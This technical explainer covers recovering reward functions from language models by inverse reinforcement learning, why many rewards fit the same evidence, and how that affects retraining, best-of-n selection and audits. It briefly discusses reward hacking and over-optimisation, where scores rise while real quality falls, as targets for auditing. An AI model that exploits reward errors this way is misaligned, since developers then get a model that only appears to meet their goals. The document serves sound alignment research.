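# How far a recovered reward model can be trusted to steer a language model when many rewards fit the same evidence

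## What it means to recover a reward and steer a model with it

A reward model is a function that gives a text a numerical score, and developers train language models to write texts that score higher. Reward recovery starts from the texts a trained model writes and works back to a reward that would account for them. Researchers can use the recovered reward to inspect that model, or to train and guide other models. However, many rewards usually account for the same texts equally well, and two of them can still give very different scores to the texts a newly trained model will write.

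### The forward direction: from preferences to a trained model

The usual way to use a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers fit a reward model to those choices, use it to score the language model's responses, and adjust the language model to raise the scores. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025), a survey of the field, notes that developers usually collect comparisons because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write a good one.

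The Bradley-Terry model links scores to choices:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the two responses, $r$ is the reward model, and the left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y^+$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns a difference in score into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point about 73%, and a lead of three about 95%. Fitting the reward model means choosing the $r$ that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only differences in score, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change any prediction.

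For the training stage, reinforcement learning has its own word for the language model, the policy, and writes $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that it answers $x$ with $y$. The standard objective, which Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, take as their starting point, is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

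The first term is the average reward $R$ over prompts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and responses from the policy. The second is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model training starts from. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight, so a lower $\beta$ means stronger optimisation.

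This objective has an exact solution, and the solution explains a good deal of what follows:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. Suppose the reward model wrongly scores one text a point higher than another. That error multiplies the odds in favour of the overrated text by about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$.

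### Running it backwards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour, assuming that the agent is pursuing that reward. The idea is older than language models. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the examples of labour economists who infer what workers value from the jobs they accept, and engineers who record expert helicopter pilots to extract a reward that reproduces their flying. Sun and van der Schaar count RLHF as a form of IRL, since it too infers an objective from choices. Reward recovery in the narrower sense uses a model's outputs as evidence, without annotators.

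Recovering a reward begins with two policies, the expert policy (a language model after reward training) and the baseline policy (the same model before it). Researchers give both the same prompts and pair their outputs. In *The Alignment Auditor*, for example, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) collect continuations of 20 tokens, or word pieces, from a model before and after training against toxic language. They assume that the expert's output in each pair is the preferred one. This will sometimes be wrong, because the baseline model also produces harmless sentences, so they treat the expert as a noisy source of preferences.

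Next comes the fit. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, freeze the base language model, take its internal representation of each text, and train a single linear layer on top until expert outputs outscore their baseline partners by a margin. Bou and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the margin. Beigi and colleagues show their reward network one expert response among several baseline responses and train it to pick out the expert's. All three methods feed on the same thing, which becomes visible when one solves the equation above for the reward:

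$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

with $\pi_E$ for the expert and $\pi_0$ for the baseline. Apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward of a text is the logarithm of how much likelier training made it, scaled by $\beta$. So the evidence is the shift in behaviour between two models. The formula also presupposes that training reached its optimum, which real training runs only approach.

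The recovered reward can steer a model in several ways. The most thorough is fine-tuning, which substitutes the recovered reward for $R$ in the training objective and runs reinforcement learning again, on the old baseline or on a different model. Best-of-n selection doesn't change the model. It draws $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, which is simple but takes more compute at every use. Guided decoding uses the reward to reweight the candidates for the next token while the model is writing. Sun and van der Schaar note a mismatch in guided decoding, since a reward fitted to finished texts is applied to fragments.

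### Who recovers rewards, and why

Much of this work aims to help people audit language models. A developer may know which reward model was used in training but not which of its quirks the language model picked up, and an outsider may have only the language model's outputs. Joselowitz and colleagues present reward recovery as a diagnostic tool for such cases. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) refines recovery by concentrating on the pairs that a recovered reward misjudges or scores almost equally. Beigi and colleagues break the recovered reward into components that a person can read and look for those with unusually large contributions on known examples of reward hacking (behaviour that earns a high score by exploiting an error in the reward). They then retrain the language model with those components removed or penalised.

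In *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) propose keeping a reward separate from the model it came from, as an artifact that people can inspect, patch and reuse. They want to avoid "Alignment Waste", their term for safety training that is absorbed into one model's weights and has to be repeated for the next model. The paper proposes a research programme, and the approach remains untested on language models.

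Other researchers have good example answers and want to do more than imitate them. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce examples token by token. One mistake can put the model in a context the examples do not cover, where it is more likely to make further mistakes. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites a theoretical result in which the resulting loss grows with the square of the length of the task. A reward can score the model's own texts, including those unlike the examples, although those scores are not guaranteed to be right.

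Several papers from 2026 train language models on recovered rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (Cheng, Ma et al., 2026) uses IRL to fit a separate reward model for each of seven categories of harm, then trains against them with more weight on difficult cases. The paper reports better safety than every method compared, with no loss of usefulness. *rePIRL* (2026) applies the idea to reasoning, with a reward for each step of a solution.

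*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) recovers a reward from demonstrations and uses it to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. In the main experiments, GPT-5.1 rather than humans wrote the demonstrations, which are answers for adult and for child users. The reward is a small classifier that separates these answers from a model's own using eight features, including length, topic, and another model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. A further model judged the trained models' answers against the original model's. Supervised fine-tuning on 4,000 demonstrations won 79.0% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. Following it with reinforcement learning on the recovered reward raised this to 85.8%, while following it with maximising the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings lowered it to 73.8%. The demonstrations apparently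 carry information about how much of each quality a good answer has, which is lost when the average is simply maximised. Without fine-tuning first, the recovered reward reached only 72.1%, less than fine-tuning alone.

Whether any deployed system uses a recovered reward depends on how broadly one defines the term. Sun and van der Schaar describe reward models fitted to human preferences as a core technique of large-scale RLHF, and under their broad definition this is IRL in everyday use. For rewards recovered from a model's outputs, the published evidence consists of experiments on research models, many of them small. Joselowitz and colleagues used models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, and Wiliński and colleagues used models with three to four billion. This literature documents no product that runs on such a reward, but that is only weak evidence that none exists, since a developer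 could use one without announcing it.

### When several rewards fit

Non-identifiability means that several different rewards fit the evidence equally well, even with unlimited data of that kind. Suppose a baseline model insults people and addresses them as "you" in every output, and after training it does neither. A reward that penalises insults and a reward that penalises the word "you" both rank the trained model's output above the baseline's in every pair, but only the second penalises "thank you".

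Neither more pairs of the same sort nor a better algorithm helps, because, as Kang stresses, the failure lies in the problem itself and no estimator could avoid it. The rewards that still fit the evidence form the candidate set. Some differ harmlessly, like two scores that are a constant apart, and others differ harmfully, as the insult and the pronoun do. Which differences are harmless is a mathematical question with fairly exact answers.

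One response is to report a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. Bou and colleagues start with a prior, the distribution over possible rewards before seeing the evidence, and update it on the pairs by Bayes' rule to get a posterior. Where plausible rewards disagree about a text, the posterior shows epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which reward is right. Learning more about the reward does not remove noise in the labels, because the choice between two equally mild sentences may be random even for somebody who knows the reward exactly. The posterior also covers only the rewards its designers allowed for, so if their features cannot express the difference between an insult and a pronoun, it can be narrow and wrong.

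### Three kinds of trust

People who call a recovered reward "accurate" may have any of three claims in mind, and the evidence for them differs.

The easiest claim to check is that the reward *predicts preferences*. The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out text pairs in which the reward scores the preferred text higher. But held-out pairs normally come from the same two policies as the pairs used for fitting, so this test can't distinguish between rewards that fit that kind of evidence equally well, such as the pronoun reward and the insult reward.

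A stronger claim is that the reward explains what the expert was trained for. Testing this requires the ground-truth reward, the one used to train the expert, which outsiders have only in experiments they set up themselves. Beigi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between recovered and ground-truth rewards in such experiments. They also say that their method does not need the exact training reward, only one that faithfully explains the change in behaviour. That standard is reasonable for some audits, but it cannot distinguish the insult from the pronoun when both explain the change. An auditor of someone else's model has no ground-truth reward for comparison and must hope that the experimental result carries over.

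A developer needs a reward that is *safe to optimise*. Training or selecting hard on an imperfect reward leads to over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it stood for falls. The policy moves towards texts that neither the expert nor the baseline wrote often, about which the pairs give the least evidence.

Good prediction does not carry over even to mild optimisation. Given a random demonstration and a random model output, the classifiers of Wiliński and colleagues scored the demonstration higher 83% of the time for adult users and 91% for children. When the same classifiers chose the best of 16 responses from one model, their choice beat a random alternative in only 58.2% of untied comparisons, and for adults the uncertainty interval included 50%. Wiliński and colleagues suspect that the 16 responses were too alike, which is plausible, and there is no sign here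 that selection did harm. Still, telling two sources of text apart is easier than ranking responses from one source, and the 83% and 91% figures measure only the easier task.

A recovered reward that faithfully reproduces the original can be bad for training. If the original reward favoured long answers, a perfect recovery favours them too. That helps an auditor who is looking for such flaws, but a developer who reuses the reward wants them removed. Beigi and colleagues include a repair step for this reason.

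Policies that Beigi and colleagues trained on their recovered rewards came within two percentage points of an even split against the original experts. This is good evidence that the rewards work at the strength of optimisation they used, but it doesn't show that they would work under stronger optimisation. Dividing $\beta$ by ten would multiply any remaining scoring error in the exponent by ten.

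## Which rewards the evidence cannot tell apart

Anyone who knows the exact probabilities of the expert policy and the reference policy, and the weight β of the KL penalty, can calculate the expert's reward for every text up to one unknown constant for each prompt. Real evidence is less complete, and each gap allows more rewards to fit it. Whether these additional rewards matter depends on how the recovered reward will be used.

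### From the policy to the reward

For a single prompt, write $r(y)$ for the reward of the response $y$. The optimal policy introduced earlier is then $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, and solving for the reward gives the inversion formula, $r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. To see why no other policy does as well, put this expression for $r$ into the training objective. For any policy $\pi$,

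$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The term $\beta \log Z$ is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. Kang reaches the same answer with a Lagrange multiplier, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit it to a 1976 result by Donsker and Varadhan. The equation above also implies that an imperfectly trained policy $\pi$ falls short of the best attainable value by exactly $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$.

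Suppose that β = 1 and that a model can complete "My neighbour is" in only three ways.

| Completion | Probability before training | True reward | Probability after training | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "very kind" | 0.50 | 2.77 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| "a bit odd" | 0.30 | 1.79 | 0.18 | −0.51 |
| "an idiot" | 0.20 | 0 | 0.02 | −2.30 |

Training multiplies the three starting probabilities by about 16, 6 and 1, which are the exponentials of the true rewards. The products 8, 1.8 and 0.2 add up to 10, which is $Z$, and dividing by $Z$ gives the expert's probabilities. An auditor who has only the two columns of probabilities can take the logarithm of their ratio to get the last column. Each recovered reward is too low by 2.30, the logarithm of $Z$, and nobody can calculate $Z$ without the true rewards. The gaps between the recovered rewards are exactly right. But each prompt has its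 own $Z$, so the recovered rewards can't be used to compare answers to different prompts.

Researchers usually have sampled texts rather than probabilities, but enough samples lead to the same reward. Let the expert and the baseline each write one completion, and suppose that the two are "very kind" and "an idiot". The chance that the expert wrote the kind one and the baseline the rude one is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. The chance of the reverse is 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.01. The odds are 16 to 1, and the logarithm of 16 is 2.77, the true gap in reward. In general,

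$$P(\text{the expert wrote } y_1 \mid y_1, y_2) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with $r/\beta$ in place of $r$. So with unlimited pairs and a flexible enough reward model, the fitting method Bou and colleagues use would converge to the true reward divided by $\beta$, plus a constant that can differ between prompts.

### When the conditions fail

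Outsiders seldom know β, and without it they cannot determine the scale of the reward. Training on the rewards 2.77, 1.79 and 0 with β = 1 has the same optimum as training on 0.277, 0.179 and 0 with β = 0.1. Economists have the same problem when they infer preferences from people's choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields, gives a rule for choice probabilities in which an option's value always appears divided by a noise scale σ, so the size of the values cannot be determined unless σ is known.

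A wrong guess at β can distort the retrained model. Suppose the true rewards were the small ones, with β = 0.1, and a developer who has recovered 2.77, 1.79 and 0 retrains the baseline with β = 0.1. The retrained model would give "very kind" a probability of 99.997% instead of the expert's 80%. The recovered rewards are already divided by β, so a penalty weight of 1 would have reproduced the expert.

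The recovered reward also depends on the reference policy, the model before reward training. An outsider who has only the expert might assume that all texts were equally likely before training, as the entropy bonus in textbook IRL effectively does. In the example, this assumption widens the gap between "very kind" and "a bit odd" from 0.98 to 1.49, because it attributes differences in likelihood that existed before training to the reward. With real text the distortion would be much larger, since common phrases are many orders of magnitude likelier than rare ones before any reward training.

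#### Texts the expert never produces

In theory, training an expert with a positive β can make a text more or less likely, but it cannot rule out any text that the baseline could write. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that if we know exactly how such an expert behaves, the reward is completely unconstrained only at steps that no run could reach. An expert that always takes the best action is much less informative. In situations it never visits, the reward can be almost anything that would not have made leaving the observed path worthwhile.

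A finite sample may contain no examples of a completion that the expert rarely writes. We can add a fourth completion to the example, with a baseline probability of one in a million. If its reward is 0, the expert writes it about once in ten million attempts. If its reward is 5, nearly twice the highest reward among the other three, the expert writes it about once in 67,000. In both cases, a thousand samples will almost certainly not include it, and at the usual 95% confidence level its absence rules out only rewards above about 10.3. With a reward of 10.3, the completion would make up 0.3% of the expert's output, but halving β would raise its share to about 86%.

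Someone with access to both models' weights can calculate the probability of any text, including texts too unlikely to appear in samples from either model. This is of limited help because training also relies on samples. If the fourth completion never came up during reward training, the reward model never scored it. Any change in its probability is then a side effect of training on other texts, and the inversion formula will count that side effect as a reward.

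#### Training that stopped early

Suppose training stops when the three original completions have probabilities of 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04. This policy is only 0.03 points below the best attainable value and has made 92% of the improvement that full training would bring. But the recovered gap between "very kind" and "an idiot" is 1.95 instead of 2.77, an error of 30%.

A model's outputs alone cannot show whether it optimised a reward, because any policy that can produce the same texts as its reference is the exact optimum for some reward, namely β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference's. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show more generally that fitting a policy by maximum likelihood is equivalent to fitting a reward of this form. The procedure therefore yields a reward whether or not the model ever optimised one.

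In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) treat such failures as a general problem. Every IRL method assumes a behavioural model, a rule connecting the reward to the behaviour, and in practice the assumed rule is never quite right. Skalse and Abate ask whether a slightly wrong rule leads to a slightly wrong reward or a very wrong one, and derive exact conditions under which the standard rules tolerate an error. They also review experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), who found that a wrong rule can cause large errors in the inferred reward, though the errors shrank as the rule improved.

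Inferring an agent's decision rule from the same behaviour does not easily solve the problem either, since an agent that maximises $r$ acts exactly like one that minimises $-r$. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that a learner that prefers simple explanations always faces degenerate solutions when it infers the rule and the reward together. Language models are probably easier to study this way than people, because a developer knows the training algorithm, whereas nobody fully understands how human preferences lead to actions.

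#### Few samples and entangled features

Many recovered rewards are weighted sums of features, $r(y) = \sum_i \theta_i\,\phi_i(y)$, where the features $\phi_i$ might be the presence of an insult, the length, or the entries of a model's internal representation. For such rewards, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error in the weights $\theta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of expert samples, so halving the error takes about four times as many samples. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate when the true reward has the assumed form and each action fully determines the next state, as in text generation.

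Their measure of error gives each combination of features its own importance. For whole responses, this is the combination's variance across the expert's responses to the same prompt, divided by β. A combination that never varies has an importance of zero, and the theorem gives no guarantee about it. (The basic version of the theorem assumes that no such combination exists.) In the earlier example of insults and the word "you", suppose every sampled text contains both or neither. Weights of −1 on insults and 0 on "you" then give these texts the same scores as weights of 0 and −1, or −3 and +2. But the last pair gives a bonus to a text that says "you" without insulting anyone.

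If one feature occasionally occurs without the other, their weights can be identified in principle but are hard to estimate. Suppose each feature occurs in half the texts, and 1% of texts contain one without the other. The difference between the features then has a variance of about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for either feature alone, so separating their weights takes roughly 25 times as many samples as estimating their joint effect. Real text features are often correlated like this. Before fitting anything, an auditor can at least look for combinations of features whose weights the evidence leaves undetermined, because these combinations don't depend on the true weights.

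### Rewards that arrive step by step

Most of the theory of IRL gives a reward for each step rather than for a finished product. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. This opens up another ambiguity, *potential shaping*. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each unfinished text, and let it be zero for finished ones. Then add to each token's reward the change in Φ that the token causes:

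$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the text before and after the token $a$, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the additions cancel from one token to the next, and the total reward for a finished text changes only by $-\Phi$ of the prompt. For example, suppose a four-token answer earns 0, 0, 0 and 1. If Φ is 3 after the first token and 0 everywhere else, shaping changes these rewards to 3, −3, 0 and 1, and the total is still 1. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

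Ng and Russell, who formally introduced IRL in 2000, recognised that more than one reward can explain the same behaviour. According to Skalse and Abate, Ng and Russell described this ambiguity for an expert that acts optimally and a reward that depends only on the state. Optimal behaviour is weak evidence because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the observed one. The KL penalty rules out a zero reward if the trained model really differs from its baseline, since with that reward the two would be identical.

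Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied an expert with an entropy bonus, whose behaviour follows the softmax rule, and let the reward depend on the action as well as the state. The characteristic ambiguity in this setting is shaping, which changes the reward without changing the expert's behaviour. They also showed that observing an expert in several environments can narrow this ambiguity.

Skalse and colleagues extended the analysis to rewards that also depend on what happens after the action, and to comparisons as well as demonstrations. Demonstrations from a softmax expert cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping, in the values of unreachable steps, or by a third change that matters only when an action's outcome is uncertain. Noisy comparisons of complete runs narrow the ambiguity to unreachable steps and shaping that moves every complete run by the same constant. If people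 also compare fragments of every kind, including a single step against nothing, only the rewards of impossible steps remain undetermined.

Noise in the comparisons helps reveal how far apart two texts are in reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a pair in which annotators choose one text 95% of the time has a larger reward gap than a pair with a 60% majority. Annotators who never make mistakes choose the better text every time, so their choices reveal only the order of the texts. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows the harm with a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with even odds of losing 10 points or winning a fixed amount. The gamble is the better choice if the win is worth 11, but the safe option is better if the win is worth 9. Both rewards put the outcomes in the same order, so perfect comparisons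 of outcomes can't separate them.

The result holds only if annotators err in the way the formula assumes. If they make mistakes for other reasons, such as tiredness, the percentages no longer measure differences in reward.

Uncertain outcomes matter mainly when a model talks to people, because within a single response, appending a token to the text has only one possible result. Suppose users thank the model for a certain reply half the time and complain half the time. A reward of +1 for thanks and −1 for complaints averages 0, and so does one of −3 for thanks and +3 for complaints, so both lead to the same policy with these users. With users who give thanks 90% of the time, the averages become 0.8 and −2.4, and the model should repeat the reply under the first reward and avoid it under the second.

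Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new environment responds differently from the old one, a reward that fits the old evidence perfectly can have any average value. This result requires rewards that depend on the outcome, so it would not apply to a reward that scores only the reply itself. Knox and colleagues point out that comparisons of single steps contain no information about the discount factor, and the best-known applications to language models treat a whole response as a single step. The missing information makes no difference within one response, but it would matter if a developer reused the reward over a conversation and had to decide how much later turns should count.

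Many of these theorems assume finite numbers of states and actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend identifiability results to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, for tasks with a fixed maximum length. Robots with continuous movements need this extension, but it changes little for language models, since a finite vocabulary and a length limit allow only finitely many texts.

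### When ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and colleagues propose a test for whether any of this matters in a given case. Let $f$ be the function that turns a reward into evidence, such as the expert policy it would produce, and let $g$ be the function that turns a reward into the result someone wants, such as the answer a best-of-n procedure would choose. With $R^*$ for the true reward, the ambiguity is harmless if, for every reward $R'$,

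$$f(R') = f(R^*) \;\Longrightarrow\; g(R') = g(R^*)$$

Ambiguity in a recovered reward is harmless only if every reward in the candidate set gives the same result in the intended use. Whether it matters therefore depends on both the evidence and the use, so it cannot be judged without specifying the use.

The table applies the test to four common ambiguities. It assumes that the scale factor is positive and the same for all prompts.

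| What is unknown | Choosing the best of several finished answers | Retraining the same baseline with a chosen β | Ranking answers to different prompts | Ranking unfinished answers by reward so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant for each prompt | Harmless | Harmless | Harmful | Harmless for one prompt |
| The scale | Harmless | Harmful | Harmless | Harmless |
| Shaping | Harmless | Harmless | Harmful | Harmful |
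| Values of unseen texts | Harmful if such texts are among the answers | Harmful if training reaches them | Harmful if such texts are among the answers | Harmful if such texts are among the answers |

The reward's scale does no harm in retraining if the developer adjusts β until the new model has moved a chosen distance from the baseline, because the adjustment compensates for any constant factor multiplying the reward. Prompt constants are easy to overlook in audits. Someone who sorts a model's outputs by recovered reward to find the worst ones is comparing answers to different prompts, so the order may reflect only the constants.

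Shaping matters for guided decoding, where the reward scores partial answers. In the four-token example, the shaped reward gives the first token a three-point advantage that the next token cancels. A procedure that keeps the highest-scoring partial answers might discard better ones before that happens. Adding the expected future reward to each partial answer's score so far avoids this, because shaping then changes the scores of all possible next tokens by the same amount.

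If the expert policy is known exactly, a developer who repeats the original training with the same baseline and the same β will reproduce that policy with any reward in the candidate set. Beigi and colleagues report near-even contests between their retrained policies and the original experts. This result shows that the fitting and the retraining worked, but it can't show that the recovered reward is the right member of the candidate set, because the wrong members would have done as well.

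Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the test has limits. It assumes unlimited data and a correct behavioural model. Uses that depend on the optimal policy also assume that training finds it. Real training often fails to find it, so they suggest it may be wiser to require agreement on the ranking of all policies instead of only on the best one. The test also gives only a yes-or-no answer, but a developer may accept rewards that disagree a little.

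### A constant for every token

Adding a constant to the score of every response to a prompt is harmless in training, but adding one to the reward of every step can reverse what an agent learns. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on a grid that loses one point per step until it reaches a goal, so its best policy is to get there quickly. If every step earns two more points, the agent gains one point per step, and its best policy is never to reach the goal. Comparisons between stretches of equal length do not reveal the change, because both sides gain the same amount. In the grid tasks they tried, which end at different times, the standard method performed disastrously unless they corrected for this.

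For a language model, the episode ends when the text does. Suppose a recovered reward adds an unintended $c$ points for every token. The optimal policy becomes

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\,e^{c\,|y|/\beta}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Each extra token multiplies the odds of a text by $e^{c/\beta}$. With $c = 0.01$ and β = 0.1, that is about 1.1 per token, but an answer 100 tokens longer than another gains a factor of about 22,000.

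The average length can jump. If a model would otherwise stop after each token with a probability of 5%, its texts average 20 tokens. With β still at 0.1, a constant of 0.003 points per token raises that average to about 47 tokens, 0.004 raises it to 89, and 0.005 raises it to about 770. Just above 0.0051, the extra reward for continuing outweighs the chance of stopping, so no optimal policy exists, and in practice the texts would run to whatever limit the developer has set. A negative constant shortens the texts, and −0.003 lowers the average to about 13 tokens. Real texts don't stop with a fixed probability, so the thresholds would differ, but constants this small could easily go unnoticed in scores that vary by several points.

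Comparisons between texts of the same length cannot determine the per-token constant $c$. If every text has 20 tokens, like the continuations that Bou and colleagues collect, the constant adds $20c$ to each text's reward and cancels in the comparison. A reward model that scores texts as a whole has no per-token constant, but the same evidence does just as little to constrain how it scores shorter or longer texts.

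Developers can avoid the runaway effect by averaging the token rewards instead of summing them, because a constant added to every token's reward then shifts every text's reward by the same amount. They can also change the evidence by letting the expert and the baseline write until they stop on their own, so that the pairs contain texts of different lengths. A reward with the wrong per-token constant will then mispredict which text the expert wrote.

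## What was recovered from detoxified language models

Joselowitz and colleagues trained small language models to avoid toxic language and then tried to recover the reward from the results. They had chosen the ground-truth reward, so they could compare the recovered reward with it. They first published the study in 2024 and presented an expanded version at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2025. Their recovered rewards separate toxic sentences from harmless ones fairly well, but it is doubtful whether the models learned these rewards.

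### A demonstration with adjectives

The researchers first tried the method on a task small enough to check word by word. They taught Pythia-70M, an open research model with 70 million parameters, to finish sentences that name someone or something with either a toxic or a non-toxic adjective. Of 500 completions, 151 contained a toxic adjective from their list and 217 a non-toxic one. The other 132 contained neither, mostly because the model had made up a word. They then gave the model a reward of about +0.5 for a non-toxic adjective and −0.5 for a toxic one. Afterwards, 499 of 500 completions were non-toxic, but the number of different non-toxic adjectives fell from 50 to 31.

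To recover the reward, Joselowitz and colleagues treated the trained model's non-toxic outputs as preferred and the earlier model's toxic outputs as rejected. When they used the recovered reward to classify the original 500 sentences, precision was 0.73 and recall 0.92, which works out at about 79% of sentences classified correctly. Adding toxic examples to the evidence raised precision to as much as 0.77, while adding non-toxic examples lowered it. They suspect that the non-toxic examples were too alike to be informative, which is plausible because the trained model had a vocabulary of 31 adjectives.

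The demonstration relies on a list of toxic words to pick out the earlier model's toxic outputs. An auditor would lack such a list, because making one requires already knowing what the training was about.

### The main experiments

The main experiments used Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which had both already gone through one round of supervised fine-tuning on conversations from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. The ground-truth reward was a toxicity classifier's score with the sign reversed, so less toxic text received a higher reward. Joselowitz and colleagues trained the models on this reward using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with a KL penalty.

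The smaller model trained for 600 steps with an initial penalty weight of 0.035, and the larger one for 12,000 steps with an initial weight of 0.1. The paper attributes several differences between the recovered rewards to model size, but these training settings could also have caused them.

To recover a reward model, Joselowitz and colleagues took 1,000 toxic and 1,000 non-toxic comments from Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments labelled by people for toxicity. They used 750 of each kind for fitting and the other 250 for testing. In each epoch, they drew 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic comments, scored them with the frozen base model and its added linear layer, and adjusted the layer.

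They also repeated the recovery with experts whose toxicity had hardly changed with reward training. They call the rewards recovered from these experts "poor" and those from the other experts "good".

### What the loss leaves open

The linear layer computes $\hat R(o) = w^\top h(o) + b$, where $h(o)$ is the frozen model's internal representation of the text $o$, and $w$ and $b$ are the numbers to be fitted. The loss printed in the paper can be written as

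$$\ell(x)=\max(-x,\,-2x),\qquad x=\hat R(o^+)-\hat R(o^-)$$

where $o^+$ is the preferred, non-toxic text and $o^-$ the toxic one. A pair in the wrong order costs twice as much as a pair in the right order earns, which is why Joselowitz and colleagues call the loss asymmetric.

The offset $b$ cancels in the subtraction, so fitting never changes it. This affects the study's accuracy figures, which come from classifying a sentence as harmless when its score is above zero and toxic when it is below, because this loss doesn't determine where zero falls. It would do no harm if the reward were used only to rank texts or retrain a model.

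The poor 70M reward has an average score near 406 for both toxic and non-toxic sentences, so classification at zero labels every sentence harmless. Joselowitz and colleagues also tested how well the rewards withstand random noise. The good 70M reward got worse with noise of only 0.01, while the poor rewards barely changed, which they attribute to the large average scores. A reward can therefore pass this robustness test because its scores are far from zero, even if it can't recognise toxicity at all.

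The loss doesn't determine the scale either. Suppose a reward puts one pair in the right order by 3 points and another in the wrong order by 1 point. The total loss is −3 + 2 = −1, because a gap in the wrong order counts double. Doubling the weights doubles both gaps and lowers the loss to −2. Larger weights keep lowering it without limit, so no set of weights is best, and the size of the scores depends on when fitting stops. If the two gaps were 1 point each, the total would be +1, and the loss would be lowest with all the weights at zero.

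Max-margin methods usually avoid this by limiting the length of the weight vector. The paper's general algorithm has such a limit, but its loss formula does not. Joselowitz and colleagues also mention a minimum margin and a penalty factor, both 5 for the smaller model and 10 for the larger. These don't match the formula, so the code may have used a different loss. A minimum margin would stop the scores from shrinking to zero, but any loss that depends only on score differences leaves the offset undetermined.

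### How accurate the recovered rewards are

In the main text, Joselowitz and colleagues report accuracies of 84.15% for the good 70M reward and 88.52% for the good 410M reward, and conclude that both slightly outperform the ground-truth classifier. Their appendix splits the test results into sensitivity (the share of toxic sentences the reward flags) and specificity (the share of non-toxic sentences it passes). The test set has 250 sentences of each kind, so overall accuracy should be the average of sensitivity and specificity.

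| Recovered reward | Specificity | Sensitivity | Accuracy these imply | Accuracy in the main text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M, good | 99.2% | 50.0% | 74.6% | 84.15% |
| 410M, good | 74.0% | 95.2% | 84.6% | 88.52% |
| 70M, poor | 100% | 0% | 50.0% | – |
| 410M, poor | 97.6% | 18.4% | 58.0% | – |

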